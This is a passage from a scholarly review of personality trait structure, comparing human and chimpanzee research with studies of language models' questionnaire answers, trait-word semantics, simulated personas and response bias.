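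This is weaker evidence for a hierarchy than it may seem. The researchers made the factors in each solution uncorrelated, which they concede is a poor fit for a hierarchical theory. The raters also agreed little, with a mean reliability of .26 across the adjectives. The structure could also come from the human raters' ideas about which traits belong together. Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues (2012) tested this possibility in *All too human?* with ratings of chimpanzees and orangutans, and concluded that it did not account for the factors. Uher, Asendorpf and Call avoided ratings in *Personality in the behaviour of great apes*. They recorded 76 behaviors of 20 zoo apes, mostly in laboratory situations, and found that individual differences were substantially stable when they repeated the procedure after a two-week break.

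The chimpanzee studies show that an individual need not be human, or able to describe itself, for a trait model to be useful. They also suggest that researchers should expect a new kind of subject to have a different trait structure rather than assume the Big Five. If a chimpanzee's traits resemble ours, the similarity comes from either the animal or the rater. A language model's similarity to humans could also come from its training text, which contains many descriptions of people, so the model could reproduce a human pattern even if every rater were objective.

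### Six characteristics of personality

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reviews whether language models have six characteristics that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits. Most of its evidence comes from Big Five questionnaires.

| Characteristic | Evidence for it in models | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Traits are internal factors | Answers to related items often agree | Answers change with the format of the test |
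| They are stable over time | Some repeated tests gave similar scores | Another study found limited stability |
| They are consistent across situations | Very little | Scores shift with wording, assigned personas and conversation partners |
| They distinguish individuals | Some studies found different profiles | Most models give similar, socially desirable answers |
| They influence behavior | Prompted traits changed essays and risk-taking | Self-reported traits often fail to predict behavior |
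| They describe the individual well | Very little | Many items, such as "I am the life of the party", do not apply |

They conclude that models do not fully meet any of the six criteria and that the questionnaires therefore do not measure anything equivalent to human personality. They leave open the possibility that models have stable traits of their own, and suggest looking at, for example, how strictly a model follows instructions.

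The review makes a good case against reading a model's Big Five scores as if they were a person's. But "fully met" is a demanding standard, and as the previous section explained, psychologists have not established that the Big Five are internal causes in humans either. Whether a model is consistent also depends on what counts as the individual. A model that answers like an introvert when told to play one is inconsistent if the individual is the model, but not if the individual is the persona. And although most models score high on agreeableness, they may still differ by small amounts that are harder to measure.

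### Small changes to the prompt

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested consistency directly with a set of experiments called PERSIST. They collected more than two million answers from at least 25 models, using a Big Five questionnaire and another about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They gave the questions in 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In most experiments they turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so the variation came from the changes to the prompt.

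Larger models were more consistent, but even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Answers varied about as much when the items were rewritten to suit language models, for instance by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Letting models reason before they answered generally made the answers more variable. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made smaller models less consistent and the four largest ones more consistent.

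A standard deviation of 0.3 for one answer may not be a problem for a trait score. The Big Five questionnaire has about nine items per domain, so if the answers vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1 (0.3 divided by the square root of 9). If a new question order moves all nine answers in the same direction, the average varies by the full 0.3. The effect also depends on how much models differ from one another. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and each score fluctuates by 0.3, real differences account for 80% of the observed variance. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, real differences account for only 31%.

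Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behavior. That goes too far, because they measured only questionnaire answers, and the improvement with model size is evidence against it. All their models date from 2024 and 2025. Their results show that repeating the same prompt is not enough to establish stability. Contreras asked each item in a fresh conversation with a fixed prompt, and his models' scores correlated at .965 or higher between runs. A model this consistent can still change its answers when the questions are in a different order.

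### A model's own judgments

If models all gave the same answers apart from response bias and noise, there would be no individual differences for factor analysis to organize. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tested this with word ratings instead of a personality questionnaire. Ten models rated words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or morally good they are. There were over 100,000 words in all, and each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The researchers divided every rating into five parts:

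yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall average, τᵢ is how far the models as a group rate word i above or below it, and βⱼ is how far model j's ratings are above or below the group's, averaged over all words. The idiosyncrasy ιᵢⱼ is how far model j's rating of word i differs from the sum of these three terms, apart from εᵢⱼₖ, the noise in repetition k. Suppose the average excitement rating is 5, the models as a group rate "thunder" 2 points higher, and one model's ratings are on average half a point higher than the group's. Its expected rating for "thunder" is 5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7.5. If its actual ratings for "thunder" average 6.5 over many repetitions, its idiosyncrasy for this word is about −1.

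Agreement among the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, leaving 51% for response bias and noise. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. In simulated data with no idiosyncrasy, the same analysis never attributed more than about 0.03% to it. A model's own deviations on the other 13 scales also predicted its deviations on a given scale better than other models' deviations did, explaining 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance.

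This is strong evidence that models differ in more than response bias, at least in how they judge words, but it is not yet evidence of traits. A model that rates "thunder" as unusually dull might not be calm in conversation, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies predict behavior. Their method may also remove some real traits. If a model rates every word as morally worse than other models do, the equation treats this as bias, though it could reflect a real tendency to judge harshly. With only ten models, including two pairs from the same developer, the study is also too small to establish which differences between models are correlated.

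## Trait structure learned from text

Language models learn from text, which is full of remarks about what people are like. Saucier (2007), in *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, describes distinctions about personality as an important part of a language's vocabulary. A novelist who introduces a generous man is more likely to make him honest than dishonest. If kindness and reliability rise together in a model's answers, the model may have learned that pattern from how people write about the two traits.

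Such a pattern in text can have three sources. Kind people may actually be more reliable, and writers report what they see. Writers may believe that kind people are more reliable, whether or not they are. The words may also overlap in meaning, since being "considerate" already includes not letting people down. Psychologists were arguing about how to separate these sources long before language models existed, because the same beliefs and word meanings can affect how people answer questionnaires.

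### Implicit personality theory and systematic distortion

An implicit personality theory is someone's set of beliefs about which traits go together. A rater who has seen that a colleague is warm, but has never seen her handle money, may guess that she is generous. If many raters guess this way, warmth and generosity will correlate in their ratings even though they observed only warmth.

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade used this to argue against traits, and called their argument the systematic distortion hypothesis. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe the evidence. Observers watch a group of people and record behaviors such as praising, encouraging and criticizing as they happen. Later the observers rate the same people from memory. Judges also rate how similar the behavior categories are in meaning. Each set of data gives a table of how closely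 each pair of categories is related, and researchers can check which of the three tables resemble each other.

In seven studies that Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed, the table from memory had an average correlation of .75 with the table of meanings, but correlated only about .25 with the table of recorded behavior. The recorded behaviors hardly correlated with one another. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people may differ in stable ways, but concluded that it is the observer who organizes these differences into traits. In Shweder's words, people confuse "propositions about likeness with propositions about co-occurrence likelihood".

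### The replies of trait psychologists

Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that correlations between recorded behaviors depend on how researchers define the behaviors, and that counting acts is a poor way to measure a complex trait. Shweder and D'Andrade replied that this was true but irrelevant, because they were testing memory and needed a simple, direct record of what had happened.

Romer and Revelle argued that the simple record itself caused the low correlations. Observers usually noted only the category that best fitted each act, so someone who took charge of a conversation got a point for dominance and none for extraversion, although the act showed both. Romer and Revelle illustrated this with eight interpersonal traits spaced evenly around a circle, where neighbors such as dominance and extraversion correlate .71 and opposites correlate −1. If an observer sees one act of each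 kind and scores 1 for the best-fitting category and 0 for the others, every pair of categories correlates −.14 (−1/7), whether they are neighbors or opposites. If the observer instead scores each act on all eight categories, from 2 for the best fit to −2 for its opposite, neighbors correlate .67 and opposites −1.

In a demonstration experiment, Romer and Revelle found support for systematic distortion when observers recorded only the best-fitting category. But when observers scored every category, their immediate records completely explained why the later ratings resembled the meanings of the words.

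This removes much of the evidence that memory distorts ratings. But it doesn't show that dominance and extraversion are two separate tendencies that occur together, because the fuller scoring method counts a single act as evidence of both. Romer and Revelle accept that observers need the meanings of words to describe behavior. In their view, language shapes the ratings when observers describe an act, and memory preserves the result.

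In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade tried to limit the hypothesis to certain words. They distinguished verbs for behavior from adjectives for traits, and proposed that similarity of meaning does not affect ratings made with the verbs. If they are right, a list of adjectives, such as the one the Big Five came from, is a worse basis for a theory of traits than a list of acts.

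Agreement between raters helps against some biases, but not much against shared beliefs about which traits go together. Suppose Anna is visibly kind and nobody has much evidence about her reliability. Anna and her friend may both infer that she is reliable because she is kind. Across many such pairs, self-rated kindness will correlate with friends' ratings of reliability, even though no rater has a private bias. Ruling out shared beliefs requires separate records of each behavior, such as how often Anna helps strangers and how often she misses deadlines.

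### Trait words in language models

Researchers can use a language model to look for trait structure in text without raters. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, took 435 adjectives that people had used to rate themselves and their peers in a 1996 study. They placed each adjective next to two blanks in a sentence about how the speaker's friends describe the speaker's personality, and gave the sentence to the language model DeBERTa. The model computes 1,024 numbers for each blank and uses them to predict the missing word. Two adjectives correlate strongly if the model predicts similar words beside them.

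Cutler and Condon then analyzed these correlations in the same way as the human ratings. Each row in the model's table was one of the 1,024 numbers, rather than one person's rating of someone as in the human table, so the model's table contained no individuals.

The first three unrotated components matched those from the human ratings with congruences of .89, .79 and .79. Cutler and Condon also rotated five components and compared them with the Big Five. Congruences were between .79 and .85 for agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, but neuroticism and openness did not appear as separate components in DeBERTa or any of the 17 other models they tried. They count only values of .85 or more as fair similarity, so even the three matches are borderline.

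The largest component was about as large as the next two combined. Cutler and Condon call it affiliation and relate it to agreeableness. "Amiable", "sincere" and "generous" had the highest loadings, at .80 or more. But "intelligent" loaded .77, and intelligence is not part of agreeableness. The component may therefore partly reflect how good or bad a trait is in general, like the disputed general factor of personality. The second component ran from impetuous and excitable to sedate and reserved, and the third from exacting and strict to lax and gullible.

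These three components were fairly robust. They appeared with most of the eight sentences Cutler and Condon tried, including one about in-laws and one about an arch enemy, and with word lists of 83 to almost 18,000 terms. The choice of model mattered more. A model specialized in spotting toxic comments had only one clear dimension. When a multilingual model received the adjectives in both English and Spanish, its largest component separated the two languages, because factor analysis extracts whatever makes the words differ most, even if it is not a personality trait.

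Correlations between adjectives were also much stronger in the model than in the human ratings, with an average absolute size of .25 compared with .09. Three quarters of them had the same sign in both. Cutler and Condon reported about 96% agreement for the human correlations that were statistically significant. That figure is too high because they divided the number of disagreements by all pairs of adjectives, rather than by only the significant pairs. Fewer than half of the pairs could have been significant in a sample of 899 ratings, so the agreement was at most about 91%.

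Cutler and Condon conclude that most of what raters have in common is the semantic structure of the words. They reject systematic distortion as an interpretation, although their conclusion resembles it. Under the lexical approach, people coin words for real differences between people, so the structure of word meanings should match the structure of personality. Text and ratings should therefore match under either interpretation, and the match can't decide between them. Still, it shows that a system can arrive at something like three of the Big Five without observing a person. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), which examined trait directions inside a newer model, also concludes that the structure is latent in language.

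### Factoring next-word probabilities

*Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models as Trait Descriptors* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) uses a table whose rows stand for fictional people. The researchers gave Llama models 208 personal stories and asked for one adjective to describe the writer of each. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each of 100 trait adjectives as the next word. Common words are more probable whatever the story, so the researchers subtracted each adjective's average log-probability before factoring the table.

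Five components accounted for 74.3% of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth. Suh and colleagues match them, in order of size, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness. The first component correctly predicted, for 90% of the stories, whether the author was supposed to be extraverted.

The match is looser than these labels suggest. "Careless" had the highest loading on the extraversion component, and "disorganized" had the third highest. The openness component ran from "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" to "daring", "energetic" and "creative", which resembles extraversion at least as much as openness.

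A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories on instruction, playing characters with every combination of high and low on each of the Big Five. The stories were therefore built around the five dimensions from the start, with almost no correlation between them. The Llama models' recovery of these dimensions shows that one language model can recognize another's portrayal of the Big Five. It provides little evidence about whether five is the right number, and none about metatraits, because the design had removed most of the correlation between the domains.

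This probably also explains why the largest dimension was extraversion and not affiliation. In an earlier test on the same stories, GPT-4 identified the author's extraversion correctly 97% of the time, compared with 56% to 69% for the other domains, so the stories evidently showed extraversion most plainly.

### Questionnaires answered by simulated people

Other researchers ask models to answer personality questionnaires while playing many different people, then factor-analyze the answers as if they came from a human sample, but their results conflict.

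Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found no clean five-factor structure in any of three models, but De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, found a very clear five-factor structure. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* repeated the dictionary study behind the English version of HEXACO and found a partial match. Serapio-García and colleagues reported good validity for some versions of Google's PaLM. Zhao, Iwai and colleagues, in *Psychological Investigation of Personality Knowledge in a Large Language Model*, found the five factors with many exceptions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave newer models information about real people and usually found the five domains, but the loadings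 differed from those found in humans.

| Study | Each simulated person | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | A few short statements, such as "I love to hike" | 60 Big Five items, one at a time | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 |
| De Winter and colleagues | Age, gender, job and three remarks | 10 Big Five items, all at once | GPT-4 |
| *Applying Psychometrics* | A biography built around an occupation | 1,710 adjectives | GPT-4 |
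| Serapio-García and colleagues | Short descriptions | 300 Big Five items and several shorter scales | PaLM |
| Zhao and colleagues | One questionnaire item, such as "Making friends easily" | 60 Big Five items, one at a time | Mistral 7B |
| Zhang and Ma | A real person's demographics, other answers or both | Two Big Five inventories | Four models, including Gemma 4 |

### Why the results conflict

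Researchers disagree partly about what counts as success. According to de Winter and colleagues, Serapio-García and colleagues showed that scores for the same trait from two questionnaires correlated strongly, scores for different traits correlated less, and scores related to other scales as expected. These tests all use scores for domains that researchers defined in advance, and scores can pass tests like these even when a factor model fits badly. In the data of Sühr and colleagues, GPT-4's scales had an average alpha of at least .90 and Llama 2's at least .85, which would normally suggest good measurement. Yet the comparative fit index for a five-factor model was at most .58 for GPT-4 and .32 for Llama 2, far below the .95 that Sühr and colleagues consider acceptable.

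Human data do not reach that minimum either. Sühr and colleagues give a value of .71 for humans on a five-factor model of a similar questionnaire. With a separate one-factor model for each domain, GPT-4 averaged .78 and humans .79. Their negative conclusion is therefore much better supported for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which often failed to give opposite answers to opposite items, than for GPT-4.

Below the level of domains, GPT-4 looked different from people. Dividing each domain into its three facets raised the fit for humans to .90 but lowered it to .55 for GPT-4. Extra factors should not normally make the fit much worse, so part of the drop may come from trouble estimating the statistical model. Even so, there was no sign that GPT-4's characters had the facets that people have.

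The choice of questionnaire strongly affects the component structure. De Winter and colleagues used a very short form with two items per domain. Most pairs were near opposites, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable", and GPT-4 saw all ten items in one prompt. Any respondent who notices that the two items in each pair contradict each other will produce five components, whatever it knows about personality. To produce them from 60 items in separate prompts, a model also has to treat a tidy person as likely to be persistent and dependable. De Winter and colleagues also asked every persona ten times, in different item orders, and averaged the answers, which removed most of the noise. Items loaded .92 on average on their intended components.

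The descriptions matter because a model can only vary its answers across personas if the descriptions contain relevant information. "I love to hike" doesn't indicate whether someone pays bills on time, while a job and three remarks provide more to go on. Zhao and colleagues drew their 120 one-sentence personas equally from the Big Five domains, so the personas differed along those traits. Still, each sentence concerned only one trait, so the model had to infer its answers about the other four. Eight of the twelve conscientiousness items loaded on a common factor, while the extraversion items were spread across several.

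But descriptions cannot explain every conflict. Sühr and colleagues used personas from Serapio-García and colleagues and still got lower reliability. They suggest that the 300-item questionnaire worked better for language models, or that PaLM was better at simulating a range of people. Serapio-García and colleagues also reported that additional training made simulated traits more stable, which supports the second explanation.

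More recent models seem to do better. Zhang and Ma used network analysis, which sorts items into groups by the strength of their connections. Gemma 4 produced the five expected groups under every condition, even when given only a person's demographics. Its predictions of individual answers were worse in that condition, so the grouping must have come from Gemma itself, not from information about the person's traits. However, the models did not reproduce the human loadings in any of the comparisons. More than half of the items differed, often because the models' loadings were stronger. The differences were most common for neuroticism and openness, the same two domains that Cutler and Condon could not find in word meanings.

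The HEXACO replication was the hardest test because it used 1,710 adjectives instead of a questionnaire with items designed around the traits. In the six-factor solution, three factors resembled low honesty-humility, low extraversion and low agreeableness, with alphas above .90. The other three had negative alphas, meaning that the adjectives on each factor correlated negatively on average. This can happen when a factor includes words from both ends of a trait and nobody reverses the scoring, so the low values may exaggerate the failure. Factors resembling emotionality and conscientiousness appeared only when the researchers extracted seven factors, which also produced a boldness factor that the human study did not have. All 310 simulated people gave the same answer on seven adjectives, including "homicidal", "sadistic" and "illiterate". The researchers suspect that this was caused by safety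 training, which would have removed some of the variation that the human study contained.

### Above the domains

A model can reproduce the five domains without reproducing the correlations between them. In de Winter and colleagues' 2,000 personas, extraversion correlated −.26 with conscientiousness, whereas a meta-analysis of human studies found .21. Neuroticism correlated .29 with openness, compared with −.12 in humans. With neuroticism reversed, the ten correlations between domains average .03, compared with .23 in Musek's human data. The personas therefore show five clear domains but almost no general factor.

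Agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, which make up stability, still correlated with each other as they do in people, with an average correlation of .27. Extraversion and openness, which make up plasticity, had a correlation of only .05.

The personas may explain this. GPT-4 invented them, mostly around jobs, and jobs come with stereotypes. If its artists are imaginative but anxious and disorganized, and its engineers are careful and quiet, openness will correlate with neuroticism, and extraversion will correlate negatively with conscientiousness. The correlations hardly changed when the researchers asked for realistic people, but changed more when they asked for film characters, who were on average more malevolent. A factor analysis of simulated people thus depends on assumptions about which people exist and how each kind of person would answer.

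### Exaggerated correlations

Researchers can remove the first set of beliefs by using descriptions of real people. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, ICML 2026) uses 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires. The questionnaires have 16 subscales and cover the Big Five, empathy, loneliness, life satisfaction and other traits. The researchers gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student would. They repeated this for every student and every questionnaire, with 14 versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

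They then compared the models' correlations between subscales with the students' own, using two measures. The first was how closely the two matched in which pairs of subscales had high, low or negative correlations. The second was the slope of the models' correlations against the students'. A slope of 1 means the correlations are equally strong overall, and a slope of 1.5 means a correlation of .20 among the students typically becomes about .30 in the models.

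Larger models matched the human pattern better but also exaggerated it. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest post-trained Qwen model and 1.53 for the largest. Post-training raised the slope by 0.22 on average, but it was already 1.28 for the largest Qwen base model. Removing the questionnaire names from the prompt made little difference in a check on 50 students, so the larger models were not relying on those names.

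Part of the exaggeration comes from error in the human answers. If neuroticism and loneliness truly correlate .50 and both questionnaires have a reliability of .80, the observed correlation will be .40. A model that answered without such error could give .50, for a slope of 1.25. Liu and colleagues (2026) had models predict nine other scales from Big Five answers. They attributed the exaggeration to this error and found slopes near 1 after correcting for it. Hsu and colleagues made a similar correction but still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

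Prediction alone would produce the same result, so it does not establish that the larger models have an exaggerated implicit personality theory. Suppose neuroticism correlates .30 with loneliness, and a forecaster who knows the exact correlation predicts people's loneliness from their neuroticism alone. Her predictions rise steadily with neuroticism, so they correlate 1.00 with it. Real people's loneliness also depends on other things, such as having just moved to a new city, which her predictions cannot reflect.

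The effect shrinks as the predictions use more information. If the best linear predictions correlate R with the real scores, they correlate 1/R times as strongly with each piece of information as the real scores do, so the slope is 1.43 when R = .70. Correcting for questionnaire error does not remove the effect, because real causes, such as moving to a new city, also affect loneliness.

A better test of exaggerated beliefs would measure how much the predictions change with the trait score. In this example, a student one standard deviation above average in neuroticism should be predicted to score .30 standard deviations above average in loneliness, using the standard deviation of the real students' loneliness scores. A model that predicted .60 would overestimate the connection.

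The strong correlations in Cutler and Condon's data need another explanation, since DeBERTa was not predicting anyone's answers. A text model combines the word usage of many writers, whereas each human rater adds personal quirks. In all of these studies, personality structure is tidier in the models' output than in people's ratings, so a researcher who used simulated respondents to design a questionnaire would overestimate how strongly its items correlate with one another.

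### Knowing the structure without having it

GPT-4 generated all 2,000 of de Winter and colleagues' profiles, so the five components describe how GPT-4 expects people to differ rather than its own traits. Similarly, if a psychologist filled in a questionnaire for every character in Shakespeare, a factor analysis of her answers would show how she understands the characters rather than her own personality.

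A model could therefore have learned the human hierarchy in detail while its own traits had a different structure or none. This learning is also uneven. The models in these studies handled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness better than neuroticism and openness. GPT-4's characters did not show the human facets or the usual correlation between extraversion and openness.

What a model has learned about people could still influence its own character. If post-training works by selecting one of the characters a model can simulate, as Marks and colleagues propose, then rewarding a model for kindness may also make it more reliable, because kind characters are usually reliable in the text it learned from. Researchers could test this by retraining a model, but not by studying trait words or simulated respondents.

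## The structure of models' answers about themselves

GPT-4's simulated people show how GPT-4 predicts humans will differ. To study how models differ from each other, researchers give questionnaires to many models without assigning them a persona, and treat each model as one respondent. A factor analysis can then show whether models that rate themselves as kind also tend to rate themselves as reliable and calm.

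Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues did this with 244 models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026). They first assessed whether the items in five Big Five inventories made sense for a language model, and found that the original items did not suit models well enough but that adapted versions could. They then gave the best of the five inventories to every model.

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the Big Five domains, which Zierahn and colleagues call facets, also merged into one, with correlations of .92 or more. In Soto and John's Internet sample of people, the strongest correlation between any two domains was .34.

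Because the share is only 3%, a single score is a very poor measure of how one model differs from another. Averaging many scores could still make the differences measurable. If the other 97% were independent noise, averaging 100 such scores for each model would give a reliability of .76.

The merged domains are harder to interpret. Kinder models may really be more reliable and more open, but the same correlations could appear if models differed only in how readily they choose high numbers or how favorably they describe themselves.

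### Separating traits from response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, set out to measure how much of the difference between models is response bias. They describe a single answer with the equation

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is model i's answer to item j, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The model's trait level is θᵢ, its response bias is bᵢ, and εᵢⱼ is noise. The keying kⱼ is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.

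The expected answer is θ + b for a forward-keyed item, because the two m's cancel, and 2m − θ + b for a reverse-keyed item. The trait therefore moves the two answers in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction.

Suppose a model has a neuroticism of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0.8 toward high numbers. It will answer 4.2 on average to forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things", and 6 − 3.4 + 0.8 = 3.4 to reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". A researcher can recover both quantities from these averages alone. Half the difference between the averages is 0.4, and adding the scale's midpoint of 3 gives the trait, 3.4. Half their sum is 3.8, and subtracting the midpoint gives the bias, 0.8.

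The same reasoning applies to a whole sample. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between models' forward and reverse averages is var(b) − var(θ), because the bias enters both averages with the same sign and the trait enters them with opposite signs. With many items the noise averages out, so each average has a variance of var(b) + var(θ). The correlation between the two averages is therefore

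ρ = [var(b) − var(θ)] / [var(b) + var(θ)]

and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

var(b) / [var(b) + var(θ)] = (1 + ρ) / 2

The share ranges from zero, when respondents differ only in the trait (ρ = −1), to 100%, when they differ only in bias (ρ = 1).

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 post-trained models, asking each item in a fresh conversation with the randomness turned off, and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. For each trait, they correlated the average answer to forward items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with the average answer to reverse items, where agreement indicates less. The correlation ranged from −.69 (agreeableness) to −.82 (neuroticism) among people, but from +.61 (agreeableness) to +.81 (extraversion) among models. Response bias thus accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation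 between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations were still between +.55 and +.74, which puts the share of bias at 78% to 87%. The correlations also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues left out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, so trouble with negation does not explain the result either.

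A tendency to agree, which post-training might encourage, is also a poor explanation. Some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones, and each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire.

### What the bias estimate covers

These figures mostly describe smaller models, since 46 of the 56 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Among these, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the relation was not statistically significant for any domain. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. This comparison favors the models, because an individual person's estimated bias includes a lot of noise. Compared with the average of all the people's answers, even the proprietary models were more biased.

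The share also depends on how much the respondents' traits vary. When Sühr and colleagues had GPT-4 play many different people, it answered consistently, even though half the items were reverse-keyed. A model that can do this may still differ little from other models when it answers as itself, and then even a modest bias could account for most of the differences between models.

The title of the paper by Meyer and colleagues is therefore a little too broad. A biased model's profile does depend on which items a researcher uses. In the example above, the model's neuroticism score is 4.2 with only forward-keyed items and 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 with only reverse-keyed ones. Equal numbers of both give the correct score, 3.4. Balanced questionnaires remove response bias from the scores, but they can't create trait differences where there are hardly any.

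### How response bias creates a general factor

Many questionnaires are not balanced, and on these a shared bias can look like a general factor. Reverse scoring turns an expected answer of 2m − θ + b into θ − b. If a share q of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is

(1 − q)(θ + b) + q(θ − b) = θ + b(1 − 2q)

With 20% of the items reverse-keyed, the score is θ + 0.6b, so more than half of the bias remains.

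Suppose agreeableness and conscientiousness are unrelated across models, each with a variance of .1, and each model has one response bias that affects both questionnaires. The bias has a variance of .9, and noise is negligible. At q = .2, each score has a variance of .1 + .6² × .9 = .424. The two scores share only the bias, so their covariance is .6² × .9 = .324, and they correlate at .324 / .424 = .76 even though the traits are unrelated. At q = .5, the bias disappears from both scores and the correlation is zero.

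If all five domains followed this pattern, the first principal component of their scores would explain 81% of the variance, compared with at most 50% in Musek's three human samples. A researcher might easily conclude that language models have an unusually strong general factor of personality.

However, this false factor differs from the human general factor, which combines high agreeableness with low neuroticism. A model that tends to choose high numbers gets higher scores on every scale with mostly forward-keyed items, including neuroticism. A researcher who finds that models that score higher on agreeableness also score higher on neuroticism should suspect response bias.

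Response bias cannot explain much of the human general factor, so it is mainly a problem for studies of models. If bias accounted for 12.5% of the variance, the middle of the human range, two unrelated traits would correlate only about .05 at q = .2.

Bias makes questionnaires look reliable in the same way. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 instruments, including 24 on risk-taking, some of them behavioral tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A model that always picks the option labeled A in such a task shows the same kind of bias. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated .61 on average, and alpha was between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and for one task alpha fell to −.52. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with this measure of consistency,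 compared with −.41 in humans.

These results extend beyond questionnaires to behavioral tasks. They are also more direct evidence against traits than the 81% to 90% figure. On a balanced instrument, bias raises the correlation between items with the same keying and lowers it between items with opposite keying, so its effects on the average correlation roughly cancel out. If models had differed much in the trait, that average should have stayed clearly above zero.

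### A factor made of reverse-keyed items

When an analyst factors single items instead of domain scores, response bias may make the reverse-keyed items form a separate factor. After reverse scoring, each of these items contains θ − b, whatever trait it measures, so differences in bias make them correlate positively across domains.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compares three GPT models with 365 people on a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. Each model answered about 400 times. The human answers mostly grouped as expected, though into seven factors instead of six. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. GPT-4 had two small factors that grouped related items, one from honesty-humility and one from emotionality,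 but most of its other factors made little sense.

Average scores would not have revealed the problem. In people, honesty-humility correlates negatively with dark traits, at −.33 to −.57. It did in GPT-4 too, though more weakly, at −.22 to −.24, and someone who looked only at these correlations might have accepted the questionnaires as valid for GPT-4. In GPT-3.5, however, honesty-humility correlated at about +.40 with all four dark traits, which makes no sense if the scores measured the same traits as they do in people.

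Peereboom and colleagues suggest that human-like traits may not exist in language models. Their data can't show this, because each row was a run of the same model. If GPT-4 has a stable level of honesty, that level is the same in every run and cannot produce a factor. The runs differed only by chance and in temperature, a setting for how random the answers are, which the researchers deliberately varied. They concede that this method can't properly estimate a model's trait structure if the model is more like an individual than a population, but argue that honesty and dark traits should still correlate negatively. However, correlations within one individual can differ from those between individuals, as the example of Ann, Ben and Carla showed.

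### Why desirability survives balanced keying

Social desirability depends on what an item says, so reverse keying does not remove it. A model that learned in training to make a good impression answers neuroticism items just as a truly calm model would. Desirability is therefore part of θ in the equation, which is why Meyer and colleagues count it as trait variance. So some or even most of the 10% to 19% of the variation that they do not attribute to bias could be desirability.

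The table compares the two when each is the only influence that agreeableness and conscientiousness share. As before, each trait has its own variance of .1, and the shared influence has a variance of .9.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Correlation if models share a response bias | Correlation if they share desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .90 | .90 |
| 20% | .76 | .90 |
| 40% | .26 | .90 |
| 50% | 0 | .90 |

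This helps narrow down why four domains merged in Zierahn and colleagues' data. If at least 40% of the items in each domain were reverse-keyed, bias would produce correlations of only about .26, far below .92, even if it made up 90% of the variance. Without reverse-keyed items, bias alone could produce correlations of .92, but only if it made up 92% of the variance. Desirability could produce them on any questionnaire if it varied about 11.5 times as much between models as each separate trait did.

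Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with post-trained versions and found signs that post-training shifts scores toward the desirable end. This shift would change the correlations between domains if post-training affected some models more than others, or if a sample included both base and post-trained models. If post-training instead raised every model's agreeableness and conscientiousness by the same amount, the correlation between them would stay the same.

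To estimate the second effect, suppose half of a sample consists of base models and half of post-trained ones, and the domains are unrelated within each half. If post-training raises every domain by two standard deviations, the domains will correlate .50 in the whole sample. A correlation of .92 would require an increase of almost seven standard deviations. Mixing the two kinds of model could therefore contribute to a merger of the domains but would seldom explain one this complete.

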